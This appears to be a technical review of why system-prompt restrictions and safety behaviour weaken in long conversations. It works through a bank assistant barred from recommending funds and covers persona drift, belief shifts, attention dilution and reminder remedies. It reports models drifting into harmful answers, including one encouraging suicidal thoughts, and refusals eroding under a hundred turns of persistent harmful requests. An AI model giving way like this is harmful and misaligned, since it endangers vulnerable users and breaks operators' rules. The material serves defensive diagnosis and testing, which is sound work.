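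A model's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just written, and the drift doesn't look like momentum from earlier turns. Lu and colleagues found that the meaning of the latest user message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Earlier turns can still matter indirectly, because they affect what the user writes next.

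This makes it hard to estimate $D$ from the study, because $D$ requires the same final request after each conversation and here the final messages differed too. A model that has drifted while discussing a user's grief might return to its usual character as soon as the user asks for help with a spreadsheet.

Lu and colleagues separately tested whether distance from the default character is associated with harmful behaviour. They created 2,750 opening exchanges by giving the models different roles and harmless questions, then followed each opening with 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the default, the more often harmful answers followed, and they very rarely followed replies close to the default. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The character also matters, since a demon gave more harmful answers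 than an angel that was about equally far from the default.

Those openings used instructions to play a role, so they don't show how often ordinary conversation leads to harm. But it can, as in a case study where Llama 3.3 70B drifted from its default while talking with a simulated user in emotional distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The model did not encourage them when the researchers limited the drift with activation capping, which keeps internal activity within a set range along the axis.

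The bank has less reason to worry about this kind of drift, because questions about fees resemble the technical and practical questions that kept models in their default character. But an assistant that stays in character may still break the bank's rule. Consultants and analysts are among the roles closest to the default, and consultants often make recommendations, such as which fund to choose.

### Opinions that change with reading and debate

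Related text can change a model's opinions without changing its character. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on an issue, gave them something to read or discuss, and asked again. They also checked whether the models acted differently in tasks where choosing a particular tool implied a position.

In the discussion tests, two models debated moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns, or one tried to persuade the other. After debate, GPT-5 changed its stated position 54.7% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%. When the other model used a specific persuasion technique, such as presenting relevant facts, GPT-5's rate reached 72.7%. These conversations were related to the final question, but they were meant to change the answer, so they count as pressure rather than harmless context.

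The reading tests come closer to the bank's case because nobody was trying to persuade the model. Six models read political works of up to 80,000 words and answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion. GPT-OSS-120B changed its stated position in 6.7% of cases and Grok 4 in 27.2%, with the other four models in between. When the models did their own web research, their positions changed less often, in 1.7% to 10.8% of cases, perhaps because the research tool collected short excerpts instead of whole books.

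After reading, the models' stated positions generally moved towards the politics of the text, which random variation would not explain. Some of these changes may still be noise, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. Longer excerpts from two conservative works generally produced larger changes, while with two progressive works the change came early or hardly at all. The models leaned progressive to begin with, so they had more room to move in a conservative direction.

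A model's stated positions and its actions can change by different amounts. After web research, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 1.7% of cases and its choice of action in 9.9%. A tester who only asks a model for its opinion could therefore miss a change in behaviour, just as one who only asks it to recall a rule could miss that it breaks the rule.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether the sentences most related to each survey question caused the change. They used embeddings to find those sentences, then either hid them or gave the model only those sentences. For Grok 4 and conservative texts, the rate of change was 90% both with the full text and with the 200 most related sentences hidden. They conclude that the broader framing of the text matters more than specific information about the topic.

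The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Grok's rate was also 90% when it was given only the 50 most related sentences, so either part of the text was enough to change its answers, and the result doesn't show which part mattered more. DeepSeek-V3.1's results moved in different directions depending on the texts and the number of hidden sentences. The comparison used only three texts of each political leaning and ten survey topics, so a difference of a few percentage points may represent a single answer. Grok's 90% is far above its average of 27.2%, which suggests these texts and topics were unusually effective.

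The main reading results have no control that replaces the whole text with an unrelated one of equal length, so they give no value for $D$. Hiding related sentences is a different test. The political works also argued for positions, whereas an explanation of fund fees need not favour any fund. If the bank's customer pasted in a book arguing for index funds, the assistant might come to favour them. That would affect which fund it named if it broke the rule, but these results don't show whether it would be more likely to break it.

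### A hundred turns of persistent requests

Safe behaviour falls most in conversations that are harmful from the start. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a second copy of the model under test play a user who pursued the same harmful goal from the first message to the last. The goal was to obtain either specialised medical advice or dangerous information about weapons.

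For short conversations, they generated two versions of every message and followed every branch up to the model's sixth reply. For long ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each combination of model and goal, each running to the 51st reply. An automated judge, Llama Guard 4, labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The table shows the share it labelled safe:

| Model and goal | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
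|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

A model that refuses a harmful request once may therefore comply if the user keeps asking. We can't attribute the decline to harmless context, because the user pursued a harmful goal throughout and any earlier concessions by the model stayed in the context. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that they didn't separate the effects of repetition, length, the user's accumulated messages and the model's earlier replies.

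They offer some evidence that the history matters, not just the latest message. As the long conversations continued, the judge rated more of the user's messages safe, but the model's replies kept getting less safe. But they point out that a message that looks safe by itself can still pursue the harmful goal, for instance by asking the model to expand on its last answer.

Carryover between neighbouring turns probably explains only part of the decline. The sums in *Old Habits Die Hard* imply that about 58% of an answer's influence survives each turn. At that rate, roughly 93% of the total fall should have happened by the sixth reply, but the table shows only 67% to 75%. The comparison is rough because only GPT-OSS-20B appears in both studies. Still, the slow decline after the sixth reply suggests that something else, perhaps the effect of repeated requests, builds up over a long conversation.

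The measured decline may also be larger than the real one. Salmani and Lewis relied on one automated classifier, and they note that a hostile conversation could affect how it scores a reply. If the classifier scored replies more harshly as the history grew, the results would show a decline even if the replies stayed the same.

### What developers report about long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but it gave no failure rate. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of what the company wanted. That figure covers sensitive conversations in general, so it doesn't show how much the long ones improved.

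In May 2026, OpenAI reported gains in long conversations, including a 50% improvement in safe responses in cases of suicide and self-harm, but it didn't give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10%. The company also trained ChatGPT to use short notes about warning signs from earlier conversations. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without these notes, which is some evidence that the added caution didn't make everyday use worse.

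Long tasks can also weaken the effect of ordinary instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training for this ability produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. This suggests that models can learn to avoid at least part of the problem, and that results from older models may overstate the problem in newer ones.

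Anthropic's system cards, which describe how it tested each new model, include multi-turn tests, in which a conversation continues over several messages. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 in these tests, although some of its answers were longer and more detailed than the company wanted. It also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in the conversation than previous models did. Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent models.

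OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger came from the broader context rather than an explicit request. Those contexts contained signs of danger, so the result doesn't carry over directly to harmless conversation. OpenAI also cautions in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

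These comparisons show whether a new model handles conversations better than an old one, but not whether the new model's fiftieth answer in a conversation is less safe than its first. A developer could show that by reporting the rate of safe answers at each turn, as Salmani and Lewis did, for harmless conversations as well as hostile ones.

The system prompt can also change a model's test results. In both single-turn and multi-turn tests, Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt for claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, than with no system prompt. A company that builds its own assistant on Opus 5 doesn't automatically get those instructions, so it should test with the system prompt it plans to use.

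## How to work out why a restriction failed

Suppose the bank finds a large $D$, meaning that its assistant recommends funds more often after talk about fees than after talk about gardening. The bank has to find out why before choosing a remedy. It should first check its logs to confirm that the rule was still in the model's input when the assistant broke it. If it was, the assistant may have given the rule too little attention, or the talk about fees may have competed with the rule. The assistant may also have copied its own earlier replies, treated the customer as a professional, or failed to apply a rule it still knew. These explanations make different predictions about related and unrelated text, so a few more comparisons can often separate them, although several may be true at once.

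### Loss of attention to the rule

An attention head gives every token in the context a score, based on how well that token matches the one the head is working on. The softmax formula turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. Suppose the rule has $R$ tokens that all score $a$, and the rest of the context has $N$ tokens that all score $b$. Adding up the weights of the rule's tokens gives the rule's attention share:

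$$\pi = \frac{R e^{a}}{R e^{a} + N e^{b}} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{N}{R}\, e^{-(a-b)}}$$

The rule's share of attention therefore depends on its length relative to the rest of the context and on the gap between their scores. If a 200-token rule scores 3 units above the other text, each of its tokens gets about 20 times the weight of an ordinary token, because $e^3$ is about 20. The rule gets 80% of the attention when there are 1,000 tokens of other text, 29% when there are 10,000, and 4% when there are 100,000. Real attention heads don't score tokens this uniformly, but the calculation shows how added length alone could greatly reduce a rule's share.

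Li and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this kind of decay makes instructions lose their effect. To measure this, they wrote 100 system prompts, each with a probe question and a small program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the prompt "Always reply in French", the probe asked what to do in London as a tourist, and the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. After two copies of a chatbot had talked for eight rounds, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with the probe, and scored the new answer. The probes therefore never became part of the conversation. Across 200 conversations, GPT-3.5 kept to its prompts better than LLaMA2-chat-70B, but its score still fell by about 10%.

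The simplest version of the attention account, in which a head spreads its attention evenly, didn't fit their data. It predicts that the system prompt's share of attention falls with every new token, including the model's own. A prompt that made up 10% of the context when a reply began would make up 5% once the reply had doubled the context. But in the head they tracked, the share stayed almost level during a reply and dropped between turns. For the share to stay level as the context grows, the gap in scores between the prompt's tokens and the rest has to widen, so the number of tokens can't be the whole explanation.

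Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A language model represents tokens as vectors. In their simplified mathematical model of the network, the vectors for the tokens the language model writes stay close in direction to those of the system prompt, while the other speaker's text adds new directions. If so, the text least like the system prompt should draw the most attention away from it. Talk about gardening would then weaken the bank's rule more than talk about fees, and $D$ would be negative. Li and colleagues did not test this prediction. They also treat the other speaker's text as random vectors in their mathematics, although in their experiments the other speaker was a copy of the same language model.

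One experiment gives some evidence that attention plays a causal role. When researchers increased LLaMA2-chat-70B's attention to the system prompt, the model followed the prompt's instructions better, though its score on a general knowledge test fell. But extra attention might help even if lost attention didn't cause the original failure.

Gamage also names attention as the main reason models break prohibitions in long debugging sessions. But that experiment recorded only what the models wrote, and its length-matched control suggested that length alone wasn't the cause.

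If length is the cause, violations should rise as the bank lengthens the gardening conversation, and a conversation about fees should produce no more violations than a gardening conversation of the same length. With an open model, the bank could also artificially increase the share of attention that the rule receives. If violations didn't fall, lost attention would be an unlikely cause.

### Competition from text that scores as more relevant

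By the same formula, subject matter could weaken a rule even if the length of the text stays the same. Suppose the text about fees scores 1 unit higher than the gardening text did, perhaps because it better matches a question about funds. The gap between the rule's score and the other text's score shrinks from 3 units to 2, and the rule's share of attention falls from 29% to about 13%. Producing the same fall with gardening text would take about 27,000 tokens.

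A few closely matching passages could be enough. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 tokens scored as high as the rule, and the rest scored the same as text about gardening, the rule's share would fall to 12%.

None of the studies of restrictions measured whether harmless related text gets these higher scores. The closest evidence is behavioural. Repantis and colleagues found that their models answered questions less accurately when the added passages closely matched the question. The higher score is therefore an assumption, and a rule might also get more attention when the conversation turns to its subject.

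Related text can also compete with a rule by making the forbidden answer more likely. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. Rana also measured $P_0$, the probability that the model would give the word if nobody had banned it. The model broke the ban in 5% of answers when $P_0$ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. The curve that best fits the results is

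$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76 P_0}}$$

If related text raised $P_0$ from 0.2 to 0.6, the violation rate predicted by the curve would rise from 8% to 22%. This is an extrapolation, because Rana compared different prompts, not the same prompt after different texts. Individual prompts also varied widely around the curve.

Mann and colleagues varied the text and found that related text had the strongest effect on average, but the results differed between models. Related text produced the largest total rise in the forbidden word's probability in five of the nine models. Grammatical filler produced a larger rise in three, including Qwen3-14B, and repetition produced a slightly larger rise in the last. Competition from related text therefore probably isn't a general property of language models.

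The bank can test whether discussing fees creates a stronger pull toward recommending funds by running both conversations again without the rule. If the assistant still recommends funds much more often after discussing fees than after discussing gardening, the pull is stronger. If the two rates differ only when the rule is present, the related text has weakened the rule itself, as would be expected if the two compete for the model's attention.

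### Why attention share is not influence

The amount of attention a rule received isn't enough to explain why it failed. An attention weight shows only how much a head reads from a token. The head multiplies the weight by a vector computed from that token, and later parts of the network can strengthen, leave unused or reverse the result. The text after the rule may also carry information from it, because the model processed that text with the rule already in its context. A rule can therefore affect an answer even when a head gives the rule's tokens little weight.

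In Rana's experiment, attention barely differed between the prompts where the model obeyed and those where it failed. For prompts with a strong pull towards the banned word, the words "Do not" received 0.6% of the attention in both cases. The banned word inside the instruction received 1.2% when the model obeyed and 1.1% when it didn't. But the instruction and the question were in the same short prompt, so the result doesn't rule out that an instruction loses attention after thousands of tokens.

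Rana's results also show that attention patterns can easily mislead. The model paid more attention to the banned word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern on its own doesn't explain why the model broke the ban. An earlier version of the paper didn't report how often its proposed signs of failure also appeared in successes, and Rana corrected this along with several other errors.

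Han's attention evidence has the same gap. Han shows attention maps for two conversations in which a Llama 3.2 model failed. In one, a privacy task, the model's attention to an instruction to keep a secret was low. Without maps from conversations in which the model kept the secret, we can't tell whether low attention was related to the failure.

Different heads can also have opposite effects. Mann and colleagues switched off the heads of Llama-3-8B one at a time and found that about 27% had made the forbidden word more likely, 30% had made it less likely, and the rest had little effect. In their models, 15 to 20 heads typically accounted for at least 80% of the total effect. An average over all heads would hide these differences, and the single head that Li and colleagues tracked may not be among the important ones.

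Drawing attention to an instruction can backfire. *StateWise* (2026) describes tests of whether a model stops following rules that a user has withdrawn. Listing the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading nearly tripled the rate at which an 8-billion-parameter model went back to following them. The model presumably attended to the list, but it followed the rules instead of the heading.

### Imitation of earlier replies

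The assistant may recommend a fund at turn 21 because it is copying its own praise of a fund at turn 9. The discussion of fees would then matter mainly because it gave the assistant more chances to break the restriction.

Imitation could also explain why the models Gamage tested kept including a required incident number but stopped obeying a ban on bullet points. Each reply with the number gives the model something to copy. A reply without bullet points contains nothing as distinctive, and once a few bullet points appear, the model has those to copy instead.

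Gamage considers imitation as an explanation but prefers loss of attention, partly because some models were unreliable about required items despite having their own replies to copy. Nemotron, for example, included the required audit mark in only 43% of answers at turn 5, but by then it had written only about three replies since reading the rules. In longer sessions without added tool descriptions, it followed all three requirements more often than at turn 5, and the audit mark reached 83% by turn 10. This is roughly the improvement we would expect if the model were imitating its earlier correct replies as they built up. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

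Models also copy the other speaker. As Li and colleagues' conversations went on, the chatbot under test began to follow its partner's instructions, which it had never seen. If the partner's prompt called for joyful replies, the chatbot's replies could become more joyful too. Copying wasn't the only cause of the fading, which also occurred when the partner had no instruction of its own. A customer who keeps using the language of recommendations could have a similar effect on the bank's assistant, even without asking for a recommendation.

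To test for imitation, the bank should write two versions of each conversation that differ only in the assistant's reply to a brief aside about savings. The assistant answers within the rule in one version and recommends a fund in the other. The earlier questions should be the same in both versions, whereas they varied in *Old Habits Die Hard*.

Suppose that when every earlier reply obeyed the rule, the assistant breaks it 12% of the time after discussing fees and 10% after discussing gardening. When one earlier reply broke the rule, the rates rise to 45% and 42%. These invented numbers would mean that the earlier violation matters far more than the subject. If instead fees led to many more violations than gardening even when every earlier reply obeyed, the assistant couldn't be copying its own violations, though it could still be copying the customer's language.

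### A mistaken inference about the user's purpose

Whether a model should answer a request can depend on who is asking. A pharmacologist has good reason to discuss controlled drugs, and a security researcher has to understand how attacks work. Models usually can't check a user's job, so they rely on signs in the context. Hung and colleagues suggest that models come to associate technical fluency with legitimate intent because they are trained on academic text and rewarded for answering sophisticated questions well. This inference is mistaken when the fluent text in the context is weak evidence about the user.

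Hung and colleagues looked for traces of this in the internal activity of Qwen3-8B, another small open model. They drew a two-dimensional map in which inputs that produce similar activity lie close together. Harmless and harmful requests occupied different areas, with a gradual transition between them. Harmful requests placed in a related academic setting lay between the two areas, while the harmless discussion that preceded them lay among the harmless inputs. They conclude that the model was uncertain whether to refuse.

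That is a reasonable reading, but the map doesn't show what purpose the model attributed to the user, and it leaves out most of the detail in the model's activity. More importantly for $D$, the requests that fell between the two areas had been reworded to suit the setting, so their position could reflect the new wording, the earlier discussion, or both.

A second analysis separated the effect of earlier discussion on attention from the effect of rewording the request. It measured the model's attention to the sensitive words in 20 harmful requests. Attention was high when a request came alone and stayed high when the same request followed a related academic discussion. It fell substantially only when the wording also changed. Since $D$ keeps the final request the same, the results for unchanged requests are the relevant ones here, and they show that harmless discussion didn't draw attention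 away from the sensitive words. The discussion could still have changed how the model processed those words, because attention is a poor guide to influence.

The best evidence that a model inferred the wrong purpose still comes from its behaviour. In one small study, an abstract from a field unrelated to the requests sometimes weakened refusals as much as a matching one. If apparent expertise is the cause, a beginner's questions about fund fees should weaken the restriction only slightly, whereas a gardening conversation in which the customer mentions working as a financial adviser might weaken it a lot.

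The bank can test this by writing each conversation twice, once with a customer who sounds like a beginner and once with one who sounds like an adviser, and ending both with an identically worded question. The bank's rule makes no exception for advisers, so any rise in recommendations to them is a failure. For a trained refusal, some change may be appropriate, so the tester has to decide in advance which requests a professional's purpose would justify.

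### Failure to apply a remembered rule

A model can break a rule it can recite, and most failures in Zhu and Yuan's main test were of this kind. They tested recall in a copy of each test conversation, so they could compare recall with compliance case by case. The comparison shows how often a model states the rule but breaks it, and how often it follows the rule but can't state it.

Comparing average recall and compliance rates would miss some of these cases. Suppose a model states the rule but breaks it in 10% of conversations, follows it but can't state it in another 10%, and both states and follows it in the remaining 80%. Recall and compliance would both average 90%, even though they disagree in 20% of conversations.

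Han's evidence on this point is weaker. GPT-4o repeated earlier instructions well, averaging 0.82 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and scoring 1 in 61% of cases. But those conversations were separate from the ones in which models revealed secrets, so although GPT-4o can usually retrieve an instruction, it may not have remembered the one it broke.

A correct answer to a recall probe shows that the rule is available, but loss of attention may still be why it failed to control the answer. A question about the rule matches the rule's tokens, so it can raise their scores. In the earlier example, the rule scored 3 units above 10,000 tokens of other text and got 29% of the attention. If a direct question raised the gap to 6 units, the share would be 89%. The assistant could then recite the rule perfectly and still give it much less weight when the customer asks which fund to buy.

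In Rana's experiment, among prompts with a similarly strong pull towards the banned word, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.90 when the model obeyed but by only 0.19 when it failed. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, which is that the word appeared. Successes and failures looked almost the same until the last six of the network's 28 layers. In those layers, failures showed a stronger push towards the word from the components that process each token separately, and a weaker push against it from attention.

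Rana then replaced the model's late internal state with the state from a run without the ban. In the successful cases, the banned word became more likely, as expected if the ban had been working. In the failures it became less likely, which suggests that the ban had been making the word more likely. Naming the word had raised its probability in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. These results are for one small model giving one-word answers, so larger models in long conversations may fail differently.

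A model may also fail to apply a rule because of the demands of the task. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports tests in which models had to follow a formatting instruction while answering other questions. Instructions about how to end a reply were among the most fragile, and compliance with one of them fell by 50% for a DeepSeek model. The researchers attribute this to the instruction losing prominence as the model writes its answer. That fits poorly with the steady attention that Li and colleagues saw during a reply, though the two studies used different models. Making the instruction more prominent helped most when the task included a long news article. But this would help whether the cause was the demands of the task or the loss of prominence, so the improvement doesn't show which explanation is right.

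Training a model to keep track of its rules doesn't guarantee that it will act on them. In another *StateWise* test, a trained model wrote out exactly which rules were active and which the user had withdrawn on 92% of turns in conversations like those it had trained on. In new kinds of conversation, it went back to withdrawn rules 24.6% of the time, up from 13.0% before training. The model followed rules it should have dropped, which is the reverse of the bank's problem, but the gap between stating the rules and acting on them is similar.

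The bank can narrow down the cause by using separate copies of the conversation to ask the assistant what the rule is and whether its earlier answer broke it. If the assistant can't state the rule, it may have lost track of it or may be refusing to reveal it. If it states the rule but says that naming a fund is allowed, it has probably misunderstood what the rule covers, and clearer wording might help. If it recognises the violation, it can interpret the rule correctly but failed to apply it when it answered.

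If the assistant fails to apply a rule, we can't firmly predict $D$, because it depends on the cause of the failure. If the task is too demanding, a conversation about gardening should do as much harm as an equally demanding one about fees. If the pull of the forbidden answer overrides the rule, the conversation about fees should do more harm. In both cases, the assistant should be able to state the rule about equally well after either conversation.

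### A diagnosis for the bank

The bank should start with fixed conversations in which every reply obeys the rule, then change one thing at a time. None of the tests below need access to the model's internal activity, and more than one may give a positive result.

| Possible cause | What the bank changes | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of attention through length | The length of both conversations | Violations rise with length, but fees are no worse than gardening at the same length |
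| Competition from related text | The subject, from gardening to mortgages to fund fees, at the same length | Violations rise with closeness even when every earlier reply obeys the rule |
| Imitation of earlier replies | One earlier reply, so that it recommends a fund | Violations jump after both subjects |
| Mistaken inference about purpose | The customer's apparent job | Violations rise when the customer seems to be an adviser, even after gardening |
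| Failure to apply the rule | Nothing; the bank questions the assistant in a separate copy | The assistant states the rule and recognises that its answer broke it |

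## Restating the restriction during a session

The simplest remedy for a restriction that weakens during a session is re-injection, which means restating the restriction later in the context so that it is closer to the next answer. It is a natural choice if the bank's tests point to lost attention or to competition from the talk about fees, because in both cases the rule needs more weight when the assistant answers. It should help less if the assistant has misunderstood what the rule covers, because repeating unclear wording does not clarify it.

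Researchers have tested reminders on several kinds of instruction but haven't compared reminders after related text with reminders after unrelated text, so their results show whether restating a rule helps in general, but not whether it reduces $D$.

### What to restate, where and when

The bank first needs a record of the rules in force, which a program should keep rather than the model. One *StateWise* test used a system prompt instructing Llama-3.1-8B to write out its current rules before each answer. The model's lists matched the true rules 0.3% of the time, and it followed the rules less well than in plain chat. A larger model might do better, but the bank already knows its own rule, so it doesn't need to ask the model.

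The program then turns the record into a short reminder. The bank's reminder could repeat that the assistant must not recommend a specific investment. To prevent over-refusal, it could add that the assistant may still explain fees and how to compare funds. The reminder should probably not name any funds, because Rana found that naming a banned word sometimes made a model more likely to use it.

Repeating the whole system prompt would also restate instructions unrelated to funds. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), which describes a coding agent called OpenDev, warns that irrelevant instructions dilute the ones that matter. OpenDev therefore leaves out any part of its system prompt that doesn't apply to the current session.

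The reminder belongs near the end of the context, just before the assistant answers. If the bank sends it as a developer message, it has the developer's authority. If software adds it to the customer's message, the assistant may treat it as something the customer wrote.

Software can leave each reminder in the conversation or attach it to one request and then drop it. Pydantic, which makes tools for building agents, takes the second approach, so old reminders don't pile up. It also places the reminder after the text that the model's provider has cached (processed once and stored for reuse). A reminder in the system prompt would change the start of the input, so the provider would have to process everything after the reminder again.

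The bank also has to decide what triggers a reminder. Counting turns is easiest, but counting tokens works better when some turns are much longer than others. The bank could also wait until the conversation moves towards the restricted subject, using an embedding model to compare each customer message with the rule. If related context is what weakens the rule, this trigger targets the problem best, because it adds no reminders to the gardening conversation. But a strict similarity cutoff will miss some messages about funds, and a loose one will add a reminder to almost every message a bank customer writes.

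*Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a second model that reviews an agent's work and either sends a targeted reminder or sends nothing. The paper lists selective triggers for this review, including failed tests and large shifts in context, but the researchers ran the reviewer at a fixed interval to isolate the effect of the reminders, which leaves the choice of trigger largely untested.

### Reminders after a rule has failed

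Zhu and Yuan tested reminders on the failures they had found with StateTrack-Bench. They sent the model a message that restated the rule and asked it to acknowledge the rule and resume full compliance.

| Model | Failures | Full recovery after the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 47 | 25 (53%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 9 (75%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 6 | 4 (67%) |
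| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 5 | 4 (80%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2 | 2 (100%) |

Overall, 49 of the 79 failures (62%) recovered fully. Rates ranged from 53% to 100%, but the 100% figure comes from only two cases.

Some of these models might have recovered without help, since a model that breaks a rule in one answer doesn't always break it in the next. Zhu and Yuan report no comparison in which the model simply answered again or received a neutral message, and they don't report how long the recoveries lasted.

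In most of these failures the model could already state the rule, so any benefit from restating it probably came from making it more prominent. In the team's check at turn 50, models could state every numerical rule but followed only 79% of them, and all five failures involved counting something within the reply. Those failures probably need a different remedy, because restating a word limit doesn't help a model count. The bank's rule needs no counting, so reminders should be more likely to help with it.

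### Reminders before every answer

Zhu and Yuan also tried a three-part preventive method. Software shows the model the active rule at every turn, rewrites the rule as a condition that a program can check, and checks each answer against it, allowing up to two retries. At turn 12, Gemini's success rate was 54.0% with no help, 65.6% with the simple reminder and 78.4% with the full method. The corresponding rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 88.0%, 92.0% and 96.0%. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus started at 96.0%, so they had little room to improve.

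These columns may not come from the same set of answers. The unaided rates match the main test, which had 25 answers per model at turn 12. GPT-5.4's 97.6% with the simple reminder can't come from 25 answers, because any rate based on 25 answers is a multiple of 4%.

Zhu and Yuan report that restating the rule at every turn, the first part of the method, recovered 62% of lost compliance on its own and used 13% more tokens. The other two parts recovered 14% and 24%. These figures add up to 100%, but Gemini still failed more than a fifth of the time with the full method, so the 62% must be a share of the improvement rather than of all the compliance that was lost. If that share applies to Gemini, restating the rule accounts for about 15 of the 24 points gained, which would bring the model to roughly 69% compliance.

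Restating the rule increased token use by 13% because the conversations were short. They used between about 1,700 and 2,000 tokens, so the restated rule added around 240. In a conversation of 84,000 tokens, the same text would add 0.3%.

### Earlier tests of reminders

*Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) proposes reminders as a defence for trained refusals. It addresses deliberate attacks, so it doesn't show whether a reminder offsets the effect of harmless related text.

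A year later, Li and colleagues compared three ways to keep LLaMA2-chat-70B following its system prompt. The first repeated the prompt, hidden from the user, before some of the user's messages. The second, classifier-free guidance, ran the model with and without the prompt and exaggerated the difference between the two sets of word probabilities. The third, split-softmax, raised the share of attention on the prompt from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, for example, a prompt that had 4% of a head's attention would get 20%.

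Repetition, guidance and split-softmax all lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test, and stronger settings lowered it more, so Li and colleagues compared the methods at settings where the score fell by similar amounts. Guidance worked very well in the first round but not in long conversations. Split-softmax did better than repetition early on but worse in later turns, which is when the bank needs help. Repetition also took up much of the context window, which was only about 4,000 tokens for Llama 2 models. This matters much less for current models.

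*Drift No More?* reports tests of reminders in simulated customer service, where language models played shoppers and airline passengers with set goals. The researchers reminded these simulated customers of their goals at turns 4 and 7. They measured how far each model's word probabilities were from GPT-4.1's in the same role. With reminders, the average distance fell by 6% to 12% in three models, and a judge's ratings of how well the models kept to their roles rose by 16% to 27%. In some cases the drift resumed after a reminder.

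The researchers argue that drift settles at a stable level and that reminders lower this level. To estimate it, they fitted a line to the change in distance from one turn to the next:

$$x_{t+1} - x_t = a + b\,x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the distance at turn $t$, and the change is zero when $x_t$ equals $-a/b$. This level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama-3.1-70B it rose from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper's text describes a consistent fall. The evidence is therefore weaker for a lasting effect than for an immediate one.

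Canaverde and colleagues found that when a user replaced the existing constraints with new ones, models tended to return to their initial accuracy. This indirectly supports restating a restriction, because it suggests that a freshly stated rule can work well even late in a conversation. But a new rule has no earlier violations for the model to copy, so restating an old one may help less.

### Making a rule more prominent in one prompt

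*Did You Forget What I Asked?* reports the largest gains from a reminder. It borrows the idea of prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, from psychology. The study tested o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B on prompts that combined a formatting instruction with other work, such as maths problems or an article to summarise. Compliance was between 67% and 88% when the instruction was in ordinary prose. It rose to between 90% and 100% when the instruction was under a heading marked as important and the prompt ended with a sentence telling the model to follow all the formatting instructions. The average gains were 17.7 points for o4-mini, 16.9 for DeepSeek and 12.7 for Llama.

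The heading and the closing sentence changed together, so the study can't separate their effects. The version with the reminder also gave the model less to do. It kept the formatting instruction but dropped the writing task that the model had to complete before the added work in the ordinary version. Some of the gain may come from this lighter workload, which would also explain why compliance often exceeded the rate with no added work.

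The study is also limited as evidence for the bank's case because compliance with prohibitions, such as avoiding certain words, barely fell, so a reminder had little to restore. The tests also used single prompts. They show that making an instruction prominent may help when a model has several things to do at once, but they don't show that a reminder restores compliance with a rule after twenty turns.

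Accuracy on the other work fell when the prompt included a highlighted instruction. On multiple-choice questions, it fell from 82% to 77% for o4-mini, 78% to 68% for DeepSeek and 81% to 71% for Llama. In maths, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 93% to 27%, but this compares one problem without an instruction to three problems with an instruction, so the extra problems could account for much of the drop.

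### Safe turn depth

Gamage proposes a way to choose the interval between reminders. Safe turn depth is the turn at which compliance with a rule falls to 50%. Since the experiment tested only six depths, the formula draws a straight line between the last depth above 50% and the first one below:

$$\text{safe turn depth} = t_1 + \frac{c_1 - 0.5}{c_1 - c_2}\,(t_2 - t_1)$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the compliance rates at turns $t_1$ and $t_2$. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 53% of answers at turn 10 and 37% at turn 13, which gives a safe turn depth of 10.6, compared with 7.1 for Qwen 3.5. Gamage therefore recommends restating the rules at least every 10 turns for Mistral and every 7 for Qwen.

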